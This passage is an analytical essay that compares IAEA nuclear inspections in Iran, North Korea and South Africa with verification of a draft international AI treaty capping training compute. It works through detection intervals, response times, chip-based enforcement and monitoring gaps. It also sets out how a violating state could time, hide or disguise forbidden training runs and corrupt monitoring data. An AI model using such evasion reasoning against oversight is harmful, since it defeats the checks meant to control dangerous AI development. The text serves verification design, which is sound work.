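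The criticism is fair, because a state-specific target is hard for outsiders to judge even when they know the results. The figures for 2000 also show that inspectors miss deadlines in an ordinary year. A plant counted as partly meeting the goal if inspectors did the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the intervals, so they could miss three months out of twelve. A missed check at a fuel store usually means that inspectors discover a loss late, whereas a single missed month at a data centre could hide an entire training run.

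The draft AI treaty would also let inspectors treat sites differently depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites might rely more on automated checks and less on foreign inspectors. Governments probably wouldn't let military data centres into the system without this concession, but it would reduce access where a government has the best opportunity to cheat. If the inspectorate published how often it met its targets at such sites, the other parties could at least see the problem.

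### A significant quantity of computation

The nuclear significant quantity has a natural AI counterpart in the smallest amount of computation that produces a forbidden result. The draft treaty does not use the term, but its cap of 10^24 FLOP can serve the purpose. The time to reach it is

T = F ÷ (N × r),

where F is the cap, N the number of chips and r the useful FLOP per second that each chip performs. At the speed assumed earlier, this gives the 29 days for a thousand chips.

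Inspection planners can rearrange the formula to find how many chips could finish a training run between two checks. The answer also depends on where the violator starts. Starting from a trained model shortens the time needed because more of the work is already done, just as nuclear conversion time is shorter for plutonium metal than for spent fuel. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. For these models, the relevant limit is the draft's 10^23 FLOP on further training.

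| Time between checks | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 8 |
| 90 days | 322 | 33 |
| 30 days | 965 | 97 |
| 7 days | 4,134 | 414 |
| 1 day | 28,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 hour | 694,000 | 69,400 |

Quarterly checks would be enough for a site with 300 chips if the only concern were a new model trained from scratch. To also catch forbidden further training of existing models, inspectors would need to visit at least every nine days. Stolen weights would give a violator the same head start as published ones.

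Nobody knows whether 10^23 FLOP is the right limit for further training. The drafters call many of their numbers best guesses and warn that new methods could get much more out of a small amount of further training, or of inference. Some methods already improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer. This involves no training, so it does not count towards either limit.

The speed r is also debatable. At the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand chips reach the cap in 12 days instead of 29. The IAEA bases its conversion times on a state that has prepared everything in advance. A cautious AI verifier would likewise assume that the violator had already collected the data, connected the chips and chosen the fastest software that works. A state could even test its training code legally, because the draft permits runs below 10^22 FLOP without notice.

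The IAEA accepts longer detection times in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities, because a state without a hidden plant cannot easily convert diverted material. AI inspectors would have less reason to accept longer detection times. A declared data centre already contains all the equipment that a forbidden run needs, so a violator would not need a hidden site.

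### How algorithmic progress shortens the run

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are today. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers improve training methods. If it falls by a factor of a each year, the time needed after t years to match a model trained with F today is

T = F ÷ (N × r × a^t).

Estimates of *a* differ widely. Scher and colleagues use three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found roughly two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares newer models with older ones of equal ability and finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten. It describes this method as "quite unreliable" because there are few data.

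Algorithmic progress may be much slower for small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. These improvements, together with others from the literature, explained a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, or no more than 1.5 times a year. Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Both of these changes help more as models grow.

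This is moderately good news for a treaty, because a violator with few chips may benefit less from new methods than a large company would. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights. A run near the treaty's cap would be far larger, so the higher estimates are more relevant to it. The table applies four of the rates to a thousand chips, which today need 29 days to reach the cap.

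| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19 days | 13 days | 9 days |
| 3 times | 10 days | 3 days | 26 hours |
| 6 times | 5 days | 19 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 times | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

If research triples what a given number of chips can do each year, monthly inspections that are just adequate for a thousand chips now would be far too slow within a year. The draft's bans on research are meant to prevent such progress, so these rates would apply if the bans failed.

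Steady improvement would give inspectors some warning, but Scher and colleagues are more worried about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery today would cut the 29 days to four. If a state made the discovery secretly, the other parties would keep inspecting at intervals based on the old methods.

Progress also affects when a violator should start. A state with sixteen chips would need five years to complete a run at the cap with today's methods. If methods improved threefold each year and the state waited a year and a half to start, training would take only eleven months, and the state would have an equally capable model after about two and a half years in total. An inspectorate that finds sixteen idle chips should therefore not assume the danger is five years away.

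### When abilities are hard to predict

Recent evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders cannot easily check the explanation because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

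METR also measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, an eightfold increase each year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

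None of these figures can directly replace *a* in the formula. They describe what models can do, and models have improved partly because companies trained them with more computation, an increase that a treaty would stop. If training efficiency had also begun to improve at twice the old pace, a threefold gain would take six months instead of a year. A cap reviewed annually could then be up to nine times too high by the next review.

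Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that it is difficult to schedule AI inspections the way nuclear inspections are scheduled, by calculating how soon a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from its stockpile and enrichment plants. There is no equivalent calculation for how soon a data centre could produce a dangerous model, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and their relation to training compute is poorly understood.

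The objection is strongest against a treaty that limits what models can do. If the treaty limits FLOP instead, inspectors can calculate how long a forbidden run would take without knowing what the resulting model could do. Uncertainty about capabilities still affects the choice of the cap. If negotiators set it too high, a dangerous run could be legal, and inspectors could miss it even if they arrived on time at every site.

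Scher and colleagues therefore set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, without a catastrophe. If models of that size are the largest that governments can tolerate, the cap leaves a hundredfold safety margin. But that margin would last only about four years with a threefold improvement each year, or two years with a tenfold improvement.

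The draft includes ways to keep the cap up to date. Inspectors would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether the same amount of computation had begun to produce more capable models. The head of the technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The technical process is quick enough, but a government already benefiting from better methods would have a reason to use its veto.

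### Time to respond

Detecting a violation is of limited use if the violator can finish before anyone intervenes. The IAEA makes little allowance for this, since it sets its detection time goals roughly equal to the conversion time. A state with finished metal components still has to assemble a weapon, which leaves a little time for diplomacy, but once a training run ends, the violator can copy the weights to other sites within minutes.

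For an AI treaty, the time to respond should therefore be part of the calculation:

longest safe interval between checks = T − time to confirm − time to act.

Suppose inspectors need a week to rule out a false alarm and governments need another two weeks to agree on what to do. With a thousand chips, T is 29 days, so eight days remain for detection. With more than about 1,380 chips, T is less than three weeks, and even an alarm at the start of the run would come too late.

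These three weeks are only an illustration, but they show why faster sensors alone cannot protect a large site. Someone must be able to stop the chips before governments finish their discussions. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That would be soon enough at a site with 10,000 chips, but 100,000 chips would reach the cap in only seven hours. At sites of that size, resident inspectors would need the authority to cut the power themselves.

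The draft also mentions equipment that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. However, if the Council's consensus rule applied to a shutdown, the accused government could block it by voting no. A standing rule that chips stop automatically after an unexplained alarm would avoid the vote, but a site with frequent false alarms could then hardly operate.

The cap gives the parties some extra time if it is well below the dangerous level. If a dangerous model required 10^25 FLOP, a thousand chips would need 289 days to train it. If inspectors discovered the violation when the run passed the cap, the parties would have about 260 days to respond. The time they can safely take therefore depends on how far the cap is below the dangerous level, the same uncertain margin that the choice of cap depends on.

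A government might also break the treaty openly. Detection would then be immediate, and the outcome would depend on how other countries responded. A state that expelled inspectors and seized 100,000 chips could repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it required. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are useful, but would concentrate them at known sites, where other countries could disable them more easily. The Executive Council could also limit how many new chips the world produces each year.

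### Inspection, monitoring and limits built into chips

Periodic inspections work better if the operator cannot predict them. By the end of 2013, the IAEA had held short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states. It also uses "mailbox" declarations, in which operators submit time-stamped records that they cannot withdraw. Inspectors later check some of these records at random. A data centre could submit hashes of its workloads in the same way.

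Suppose inspectors arrive at random, on average once every m days, and always recognise a forbidden run that is in progress. The chance that at least one visit falls within the run is

1 − e^(−T/m).

Visits once a month on average have a 62 per cent chance of catching the 29-day run on a thousand chips, and weekly visits have a 98 per cent chance. But if a response takes three weeks, a visit must fall within the first eight days to be early enough, and the chances drop to 23 and 68 per cent. If the violator uses 10,000 chips, weekly visits catch the run only 34 per cent of the time, and never early enough for a three-week response.

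Continuous monitoring removes most of the delay in detection. In the experiments on chips' supply current, the median delay was three seconds. The IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems in 123 nuclear facilities by the end of 2013, so an inspectorate can operate such equipment at scale. For AI chips, the main obstacles are false alarms and the time it takes to respond to a real alarm.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather prevent violations than detect them. They propose chips with a secure processor that examines the instructions going in and out and blocks forbidden ones, such as those for a training run above the cap. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Because the chip itself would enforce the rules, its owner would not have to send private data to an inspector. An agreed group of parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

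If it worked, this design would cut the response time to almost nothing. It would have to detect when thousands of chips, each doing a small part of the work, were working on one run, and keep counting that run's compute if the operator stopped it and resumed from a checkpoint. A successful attack could make a chip appear compliant while it trained a forbidden model, so inspectors would still want independent sensors. If changing the cap required both American and Chinese approval, the chips could keep enforcing an outdated limit.

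Such chips are also years away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, and they hope that engineers could then retrofit existing chips within another one or two. If the research bans failed and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years, the earliest the retrofit could be finished on these figures, a thousand chips would need about one day for a run that now takes them 29.

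## What happened when nuclear inspectors lost access

Nuclear inspectors have lost access to a monitored programme several times, most recently in Iran. Some of their earlier findings remained valid, some went out of date within weeks, and some can never be restored.

### Iran's recordings, 2021 to 2022

Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. IAEA cameras and seals covered the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors also tracked heavy water, which some reactors need, and uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped implementing its remaining commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol.

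Two days earlier, Iran had agreed a compromise with the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi. The cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. This separated recording the evidence from examining it. If Iran had handed over complete recordings a year later, inspectors could have checked that year's centrifuge production. Until then they could draw no conclusions about it, and Iran could end the arrangement at any time.

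The plan also depended on the cameras staying intact. In June 2021, sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj destroyed one, and its recording went missing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, Grossi complained in November that Iran had not honoured a September agreement to restore access to Karaj. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, quotes him telling the IAEA's board that confidence in maintaining continuity "had been declining over time". New cameras went up at Karaj only at the end of the year, so even a full set of recordings would have had a gap of about six months.

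In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate as a result, and will not be able to restore it. If inspectors returned, they could count every centrifuge they were shown, but they could not tell whether Iran had made others. Production records and the old recordings would narrow the uncertainty for the months they cover. In 2023 Iran allowed cameras back into some workshops, but they could not record what had happened there while there were no cameras.

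Inspectors could still monitor the uranium because they continued to visit the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement. As a result, by June 2025 the IAEA's knowledge of Iran was up to date on some points and more than four years old on others.

| What inspectors checked | Last verification before the strikes |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Ore concentrate | February 2021 |
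| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Uranium stocks | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment plant at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

Without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could also no longer give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear activities at several undeclared locations.

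### The uranium stock after June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

At that point the agency had a good estimate of the stock. It put Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at 440.9 kg on 13 June, and its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. For the other 8 kg it relied on Iran's statements and on how the plants had been running. Those 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole 440.9 kg contained up to

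440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has accordingly said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports. Iran would first have to enrich it further.

The estimate describes the stock on one day. On 30 July 2025 the IAEA told Iran that verification was overdue under the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In September 2025 the agency said it could no longer quantify the stock with the same confidence and accuracy. By February 2026 it could provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

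Some claims stayed valid longer without access. After the strikes, the agency could still calculate that nearly all the used fuel from Tehran's research reactor was giving off at least 1 rem of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre, a dose rate high enough to make the fuel hard to handle. The calculation uses only an earlier measurement and the known rate of radioactive decay, so it holds wherever Iran may have put the fuel, but it does not show that the fuel is still at the reactor.

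Satellite images also helped, but only partly. They showed damage at the enrichment plants and, in early 2026, regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to verify the material there because images alone could not establish the purpose of the traffic. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) makes the same point about activity at other bombed sites. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believed that most of the stock was intact. This intelligence judgement may well be right, but inspectors cannot enter it in a material balance.

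### The plant that inspectors never saw

On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, Iran informed the IAEA of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to examine it on 13 June but had to cancel.

Inspectors never had continuity of knowledge about this plant. They do not know its exact location, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it was ever finished. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked, which the agency could not confirm. The agency offered to start by examining the design documents at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. This would have given inspectors a declaration to check, but they would still have needed to visit the plant to establish a baseline.

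The older plants would be easier to check. If inspectors return to Natanz, they can compare what they find with what they saw there in the spring of 2025. They have no earlier observations of the fourth plant, so they would have to work out from wear, residues and records whether anyone had ever enriched uranium there.

### A second war and a referral

Iran let inspectors back into undamaged facilities for a while. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged declared facility at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. They could therefore report that, as of late December, nobody was extracting plutonium at two sites in Tehran. None of these visits was to a bombed site. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran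 formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, after the board passed a resolution that the foreign minister said had disrupted cooperation with the agency.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all inspections for a second time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued on 4 June, states that the agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at declared facilities other than the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency could no longer confirm that the two Tehran sites were free of plutonium work. No bomb had hit either site in the 2025 attacks, but the December finding lapsed in less than six months because inspectors had nothing there to keep a record after they left.

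Later in June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Former officials warned in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* that verifying the stocks after such a gap would be a "heavy slog". The fighting resumed within weeks, and inspectors saw no declared facility between the June visit to Bushehr and the board's September meeting. Grossi said then that there was "no engagement" and that Tehran would not cooperate before a broader political agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

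On 9 September the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). Speaking for the four Western sponsors, the UK government argued in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the agency's statute had required the referral since the finding of June 2025, and that the board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time. Inspectors had less access after those five quarters than at the start, and their access has not increased since the referral so far.

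In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had not seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The report proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*) and repeated that the agency could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. On 19 November, Grossi told the board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In early December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

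### Iran's case that inspections are impossible

Iran told the IAEA in February that, after the attacks and under continuing threats, ordinary safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, set out the argument to the agency's board in September in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He said that no country could open its facilities during military operations, and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform. He added that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons, that the war had caused the loss of continuity of knowledge, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

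The Western powers accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But the UK government's joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), cites the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances or make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

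Iran is right that the gap in its uranium accounts began with the attacks. Inspectors were verifying the uranium almost until the attacks started, and they could hardly have stayed afterward. But the war does not explain the loss of continuity on centrifuges, because Iran had cut off that monitoring in 2021 and 2022. Nor does it fully explain why Iran has withheld the uranium reports that the agency has requested since the summer of 2025, since Iran can provide them without anyone entering a bombed building.

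Iran's answer to this last point, according to The Jerusalem Post, is that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that attacked it. A useful report would have to state where the uranium is. Whether or not this suspicion is justified, a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason to keep the location of its most valuable material secret, while safeguards are based on the assumption that declaring material does not endanger it.

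Najafi's remark about the single gram is weak evidence for the period since June 2025. With no inspectors or seal checks at the bombed sites, the chance of detecting a diversion there is close to zero, so the absence of a reported diversion is almost no evidence for or against one. The IAEA has said only that it cannot rule out a diversion.

Who caused the gap affects what other governments should do about it, but the evidence is missing either way.

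### What a return to Iran could restore

The agency's request is a practical plan for recovery. Iran would first submit special reports on its high- and low-enriched uranium and updated descriptions of its plants. Inspectors would then check these against what they found on site. Most of the uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders, which inspectors can weigh and test for enrichment. If they found the full 440.9 kg at the expected enrichment, they could be fairly confident that Iran had not diverted any of it, because Iran would have needed an equal amount from a secret source to replace whatever was missing.

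A shortfall would be harder to interpret. Bombs may have burst some cylinders and buried others. If a tenth of the stock could not be recovered, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Inspectors might never determine whether this uranium was in the rubble, had escaped into the air or was in another country.

Inspectors would also want to know whether Iran had enriched uranium during the gap. In principle, they could find out by measuring the whole stock again and comparing it with earlier records. Iran had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 per cent, and that amount would have shrunk if Iran had enriched some of it further. But this comparison works only if no uranium from outside the recorded stock was enriched. The agency has not been able to track Iran's ore concentrate since February 2021, so a hidden plant could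 have started from raw material that appears on no inventory. This loss of tracking seemed minor in 2021 because inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium, but it now limits what a new measurement of that uranium could prove.

### North Korea's missing history

In North Korea, inspectors faced the same difficulty with a reactor. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the government declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors tested this claim by taking samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and dating the plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated several rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste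 supposedly left over from separating it.

The agency could therefore say with confidence that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To help find out, inspectors asked to visit two sites that they suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended the withdrawal before it took effect.

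Inspectors could also look for the answer in the reactor's fuel. The reactor had shut down for some weeks in 1989, long enough for operators to replace much of the fuel and extract plutonium from what they had taken out. North Korea said it had removed only some damaged rods. If so, most of the roughly 8,000 rods still in the core had been there since the reactor started in 1986. More of a rod's uranium undergoes fission the longer the rod stays in the reactor and the closer it is to the centre. Inspectors therefore wanted to set aside about 300 rods from known positions and measure them.

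In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's core without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, and mixed the rods up. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, told the Security Council that the chance to reconstruct the reactor's history from the rods had been lost. All the rods were still there and could be counted, and their plutonium content could be estimated, but no later measurement could recover their original positions. American intelligence could only estimate that North Korea might have enough plutonium from earlier production for one or two bombs.

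In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Workers packed the rods into canisters, and the IAEA watched them with seals, cameras and inspectors who lived at the site. For eight years the agency could state with great confidence that nobody had touched the plutonium in the rods, although it still could not say what had happened before 1992.

In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The monitoring system exposed the violation within days but did not stop it. North Korea said by the following summer that it had reprocessed all the rods, and in January 2004 the American physicist Siegfried Hecker saw that the storage pond was empty. A good baseline was still of some use after continuity failed. Because the inspectors had known what was in the pond until the day they left, outsiders could put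 a limit on how much plutonium North Korea had gained, and most estimates fell between 20 and 30 kg.

Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, but it would not commit in writing to letting inspectors take the samples they needed to check the records. In April 2009 it expelled the inspectors again. The following year it showed Hecker a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon, at a fuel plant where foreign monitors had worked until the expulsion. His hosts said the hall had 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker concluded that North Korea could hardly have built it so quickly unless it had already made and tested centrifuges somewhere else. Nobody outside the country knows how many other machines it made, and the IAEA has had to follow the programme from satellite images ever since.

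### How South Africa reconstructed its past

South Africa shows how much knowledge inspectors can recover when the state helps them. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect that September. Inspectors had no continuity of knowledge to maintain, because the plant that made the highly enriched uranium had never been under safeguards. They had to work out how much it had produced before it closed in 1990.

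The government let them go wherever they reasonably asked, and gave them the plant's operating records and access to people who had worked there. They could then draw up a material balance of uranium-235 for the plant's whole life. At first the balance did not close, and it seemed possible that the plant had produced more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The main difficulty in such a calculation is the waste, because there is so much of it. If a plant leaves 400 tonnes of depleted uranium, and inspectors misjudge its uranium-235 content by only 0.01 percentage points, the balance is wrong by

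400,000 kg × 0.0001 = 40 kg,

which is more than a significant quantity.

After further work on the records and the waste, the IAEA judged in 1993 that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with the declaration. In March of that year, President F. W. de Klerk had publicly admitted to the bombs, and the agency had added weapons experts to its team. The team studied the records of the dismantling, visited the former weapons buildings and watched workers disable the shafts at an unused test site. It found no sign that material was missing.

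"Consistent with" is a weaker claim than a seal supports. It means the declared amount lies within the range the evidence allows, and for a large plant that range may be wide enough to hide a bomb's worth of uranium. South Africa had also destroyed many of its weapons documents. The agency did not draw its full conclusion, which also covered undeclared material, until 2010. The remaining uncertainty was acceptable because South Africa had given up its bombs voluntarily and its answers continued to agree with one another under close questioning. Inspectors cannot count on either in a state that has just expelled them.

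### Nuclear archaeology

When a state's records are missing or doubtful, the reactor may contain some evidence of past production. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed estimating that production from physical traces in the equipment, a method he called nuclear archaeology.

It works best for reactors built of graphite, like the one in Yongbyon. Graphite contains traces of boron, which has two stable forms. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly reacts. As the reactor runs, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls from its natural value R₀ to

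R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ),

where σ is the known tendency of boron-10 to absorb neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of the graphite. An analyst who measures R in a sample can solve for the neutrons:

Φ = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ σ.

Neutrons also turn uranium into plutonium, so analysts can use a model of the reactor to estimate its lifetime plutonium production from Φ, measured at many points in the graphite. In a reactor that has run for decades, little boron-10 is left to measure, so analysts use slower-changing elements such as titanium. American researchers tried the method on Trawsfynydd, a power reactor in Wales, and their estimate came within a few per cent of its recorded output.

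An operator can forge a logbook much more easily than it can alter the atoms throughout hundreds of tonnes of graphite. But an error of a few per cent matters more when the output is large, as with the yearly balance at a reprocessing plant. For a small reactor that has made 60 kg of plutonium, a 5 per cent error is 3 kg, less than half of a significant quantity. The same percentage error is 250 kg, or 31 significant quantities, for a large reactor that has made 5 tonnes.

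The graphite also shows only the total amount of plutonium a reactor has produced. It could show that the Yongbyon reactor had produced more plutonium than all its declared fuel contained, but not when operators removed the excess or where they took it. Inspectors also need permission to drill the samples. For centrifuge plants, the method is less developed, and investigators depend mainly on the leftover depleted uranium, as they did in South Africa.

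### Stocks, production and equipment

In all three countries, the easiest claims to verify again were about material that still existed. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium again next month if Iran let them in and the cylinders were intact. They would again know what was there, although they would have gone without timely warning during the gap and might never be able to account for any uranium lost in the bombing.

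Production during a gap can only be bounded. If inspectors know the equipment, the bound is simple:

most that could have been produced = highest possible rate × length of the gap.

At full power, the Yongbyon reactor can produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so it could produce at most about 12 kg in two years without inspectors. Satellite images of steam and cooling water can lower this figure by showing when the reactor was off. In Iran, the stock of 60 per cent uranium grew by 32.3 kg in the 27 days before the strikes. At that rate, the same plants would have added about 108 kg in three months without inspectors. The maximum possible amount grows the longer inspectors are absent, and it exceeds a significant quantity after about 16 months for the reactor and 35 days for the enrichment plants.

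Knowledge of equipment is the hardest to recover, and equipment sets the maximum rate of production. North Korea's reactor is large, hot and visible from space, whereas a centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that a workshop can make and a lorry can carry away. If nobody listed a centrifuge, no inventory will show it missing. Iran had more than 20,000 installed in its three known plants before the strikes. If its workshops had made another 1 per cent, or about 200, and stored them elsewhere, no inspector would have seen them, and remeasuring the declared uranium would not reveal how many there were or whether they had ever run.

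## Restoring verification claims after a gap in AI monitoring

After a gap in access, inspectors can remeasure less at a data centre than at a uranium store. They can recount the chips as they would recount uranium cylinders, but past computation leaves no stock of material to measure, and copying a file leaves the original in place. None of the main AI proposals covers such a gap in detail, so the analysis has to start from a hypothetical site.

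### Fourteen days without monitoring

Suppose a declared data centre holds 10,000 H100s. On 1 March a failure disables the verifier's cameras, power meters and network taps, and inspectors cannot enter until 15 March. The chips keep running. Before the gap the verifier could make six claims about the site, but it can restore only some of them afterwards.

| Claim | What inspectors can do afterwards | Result |
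|---|---|---|
| The registered chips are at the site | Count them and test their keys | Restored |
| The approved model file is unaltered | Recalculate its hash | Restored |
| A declared training run went as described | Re-run segments between checkpoints | Restored if the records survive |
| The chips did no forbidden training | Subtract confirmed work from capacity | Bounded |
| Groups of chips stayed disconnected from one another | Inspect the cables as they are now | Lost for the 14 days |
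| No copy of the weights left the site | Nothing | Lost for good |

Ten thousand chips fit in 1,250 servers, so inspectors can check every one. According to the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, inspectors who count chips could also examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras. These steps matter more after the operator has had two weeks alone with the equipment. The verifier's own instruments need checking too. If the reference recordings for a current monitor were at the site, the operator could have corrupted them in the way Kimpson tested. The verifier should keep a copy of the recordings elsewhere and test whether the monitor detects disguised training before relying on it again.

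The count does not show where the chips were on 8 March. This matters little if inspectors assume that every chip worked throughout the gap, in which case the site could have done

10,000 × 14 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total, 4.8 × 10^24 operations, is nearly five times the treaty's cap and 48 times its limit on further training of an existing model. These chips can complete a run at the cap in 69 hours, so the operator could have finished one in three days and served customers for the other eleven. The total could also have been higher, up to 1.2 × 10^25 at the H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

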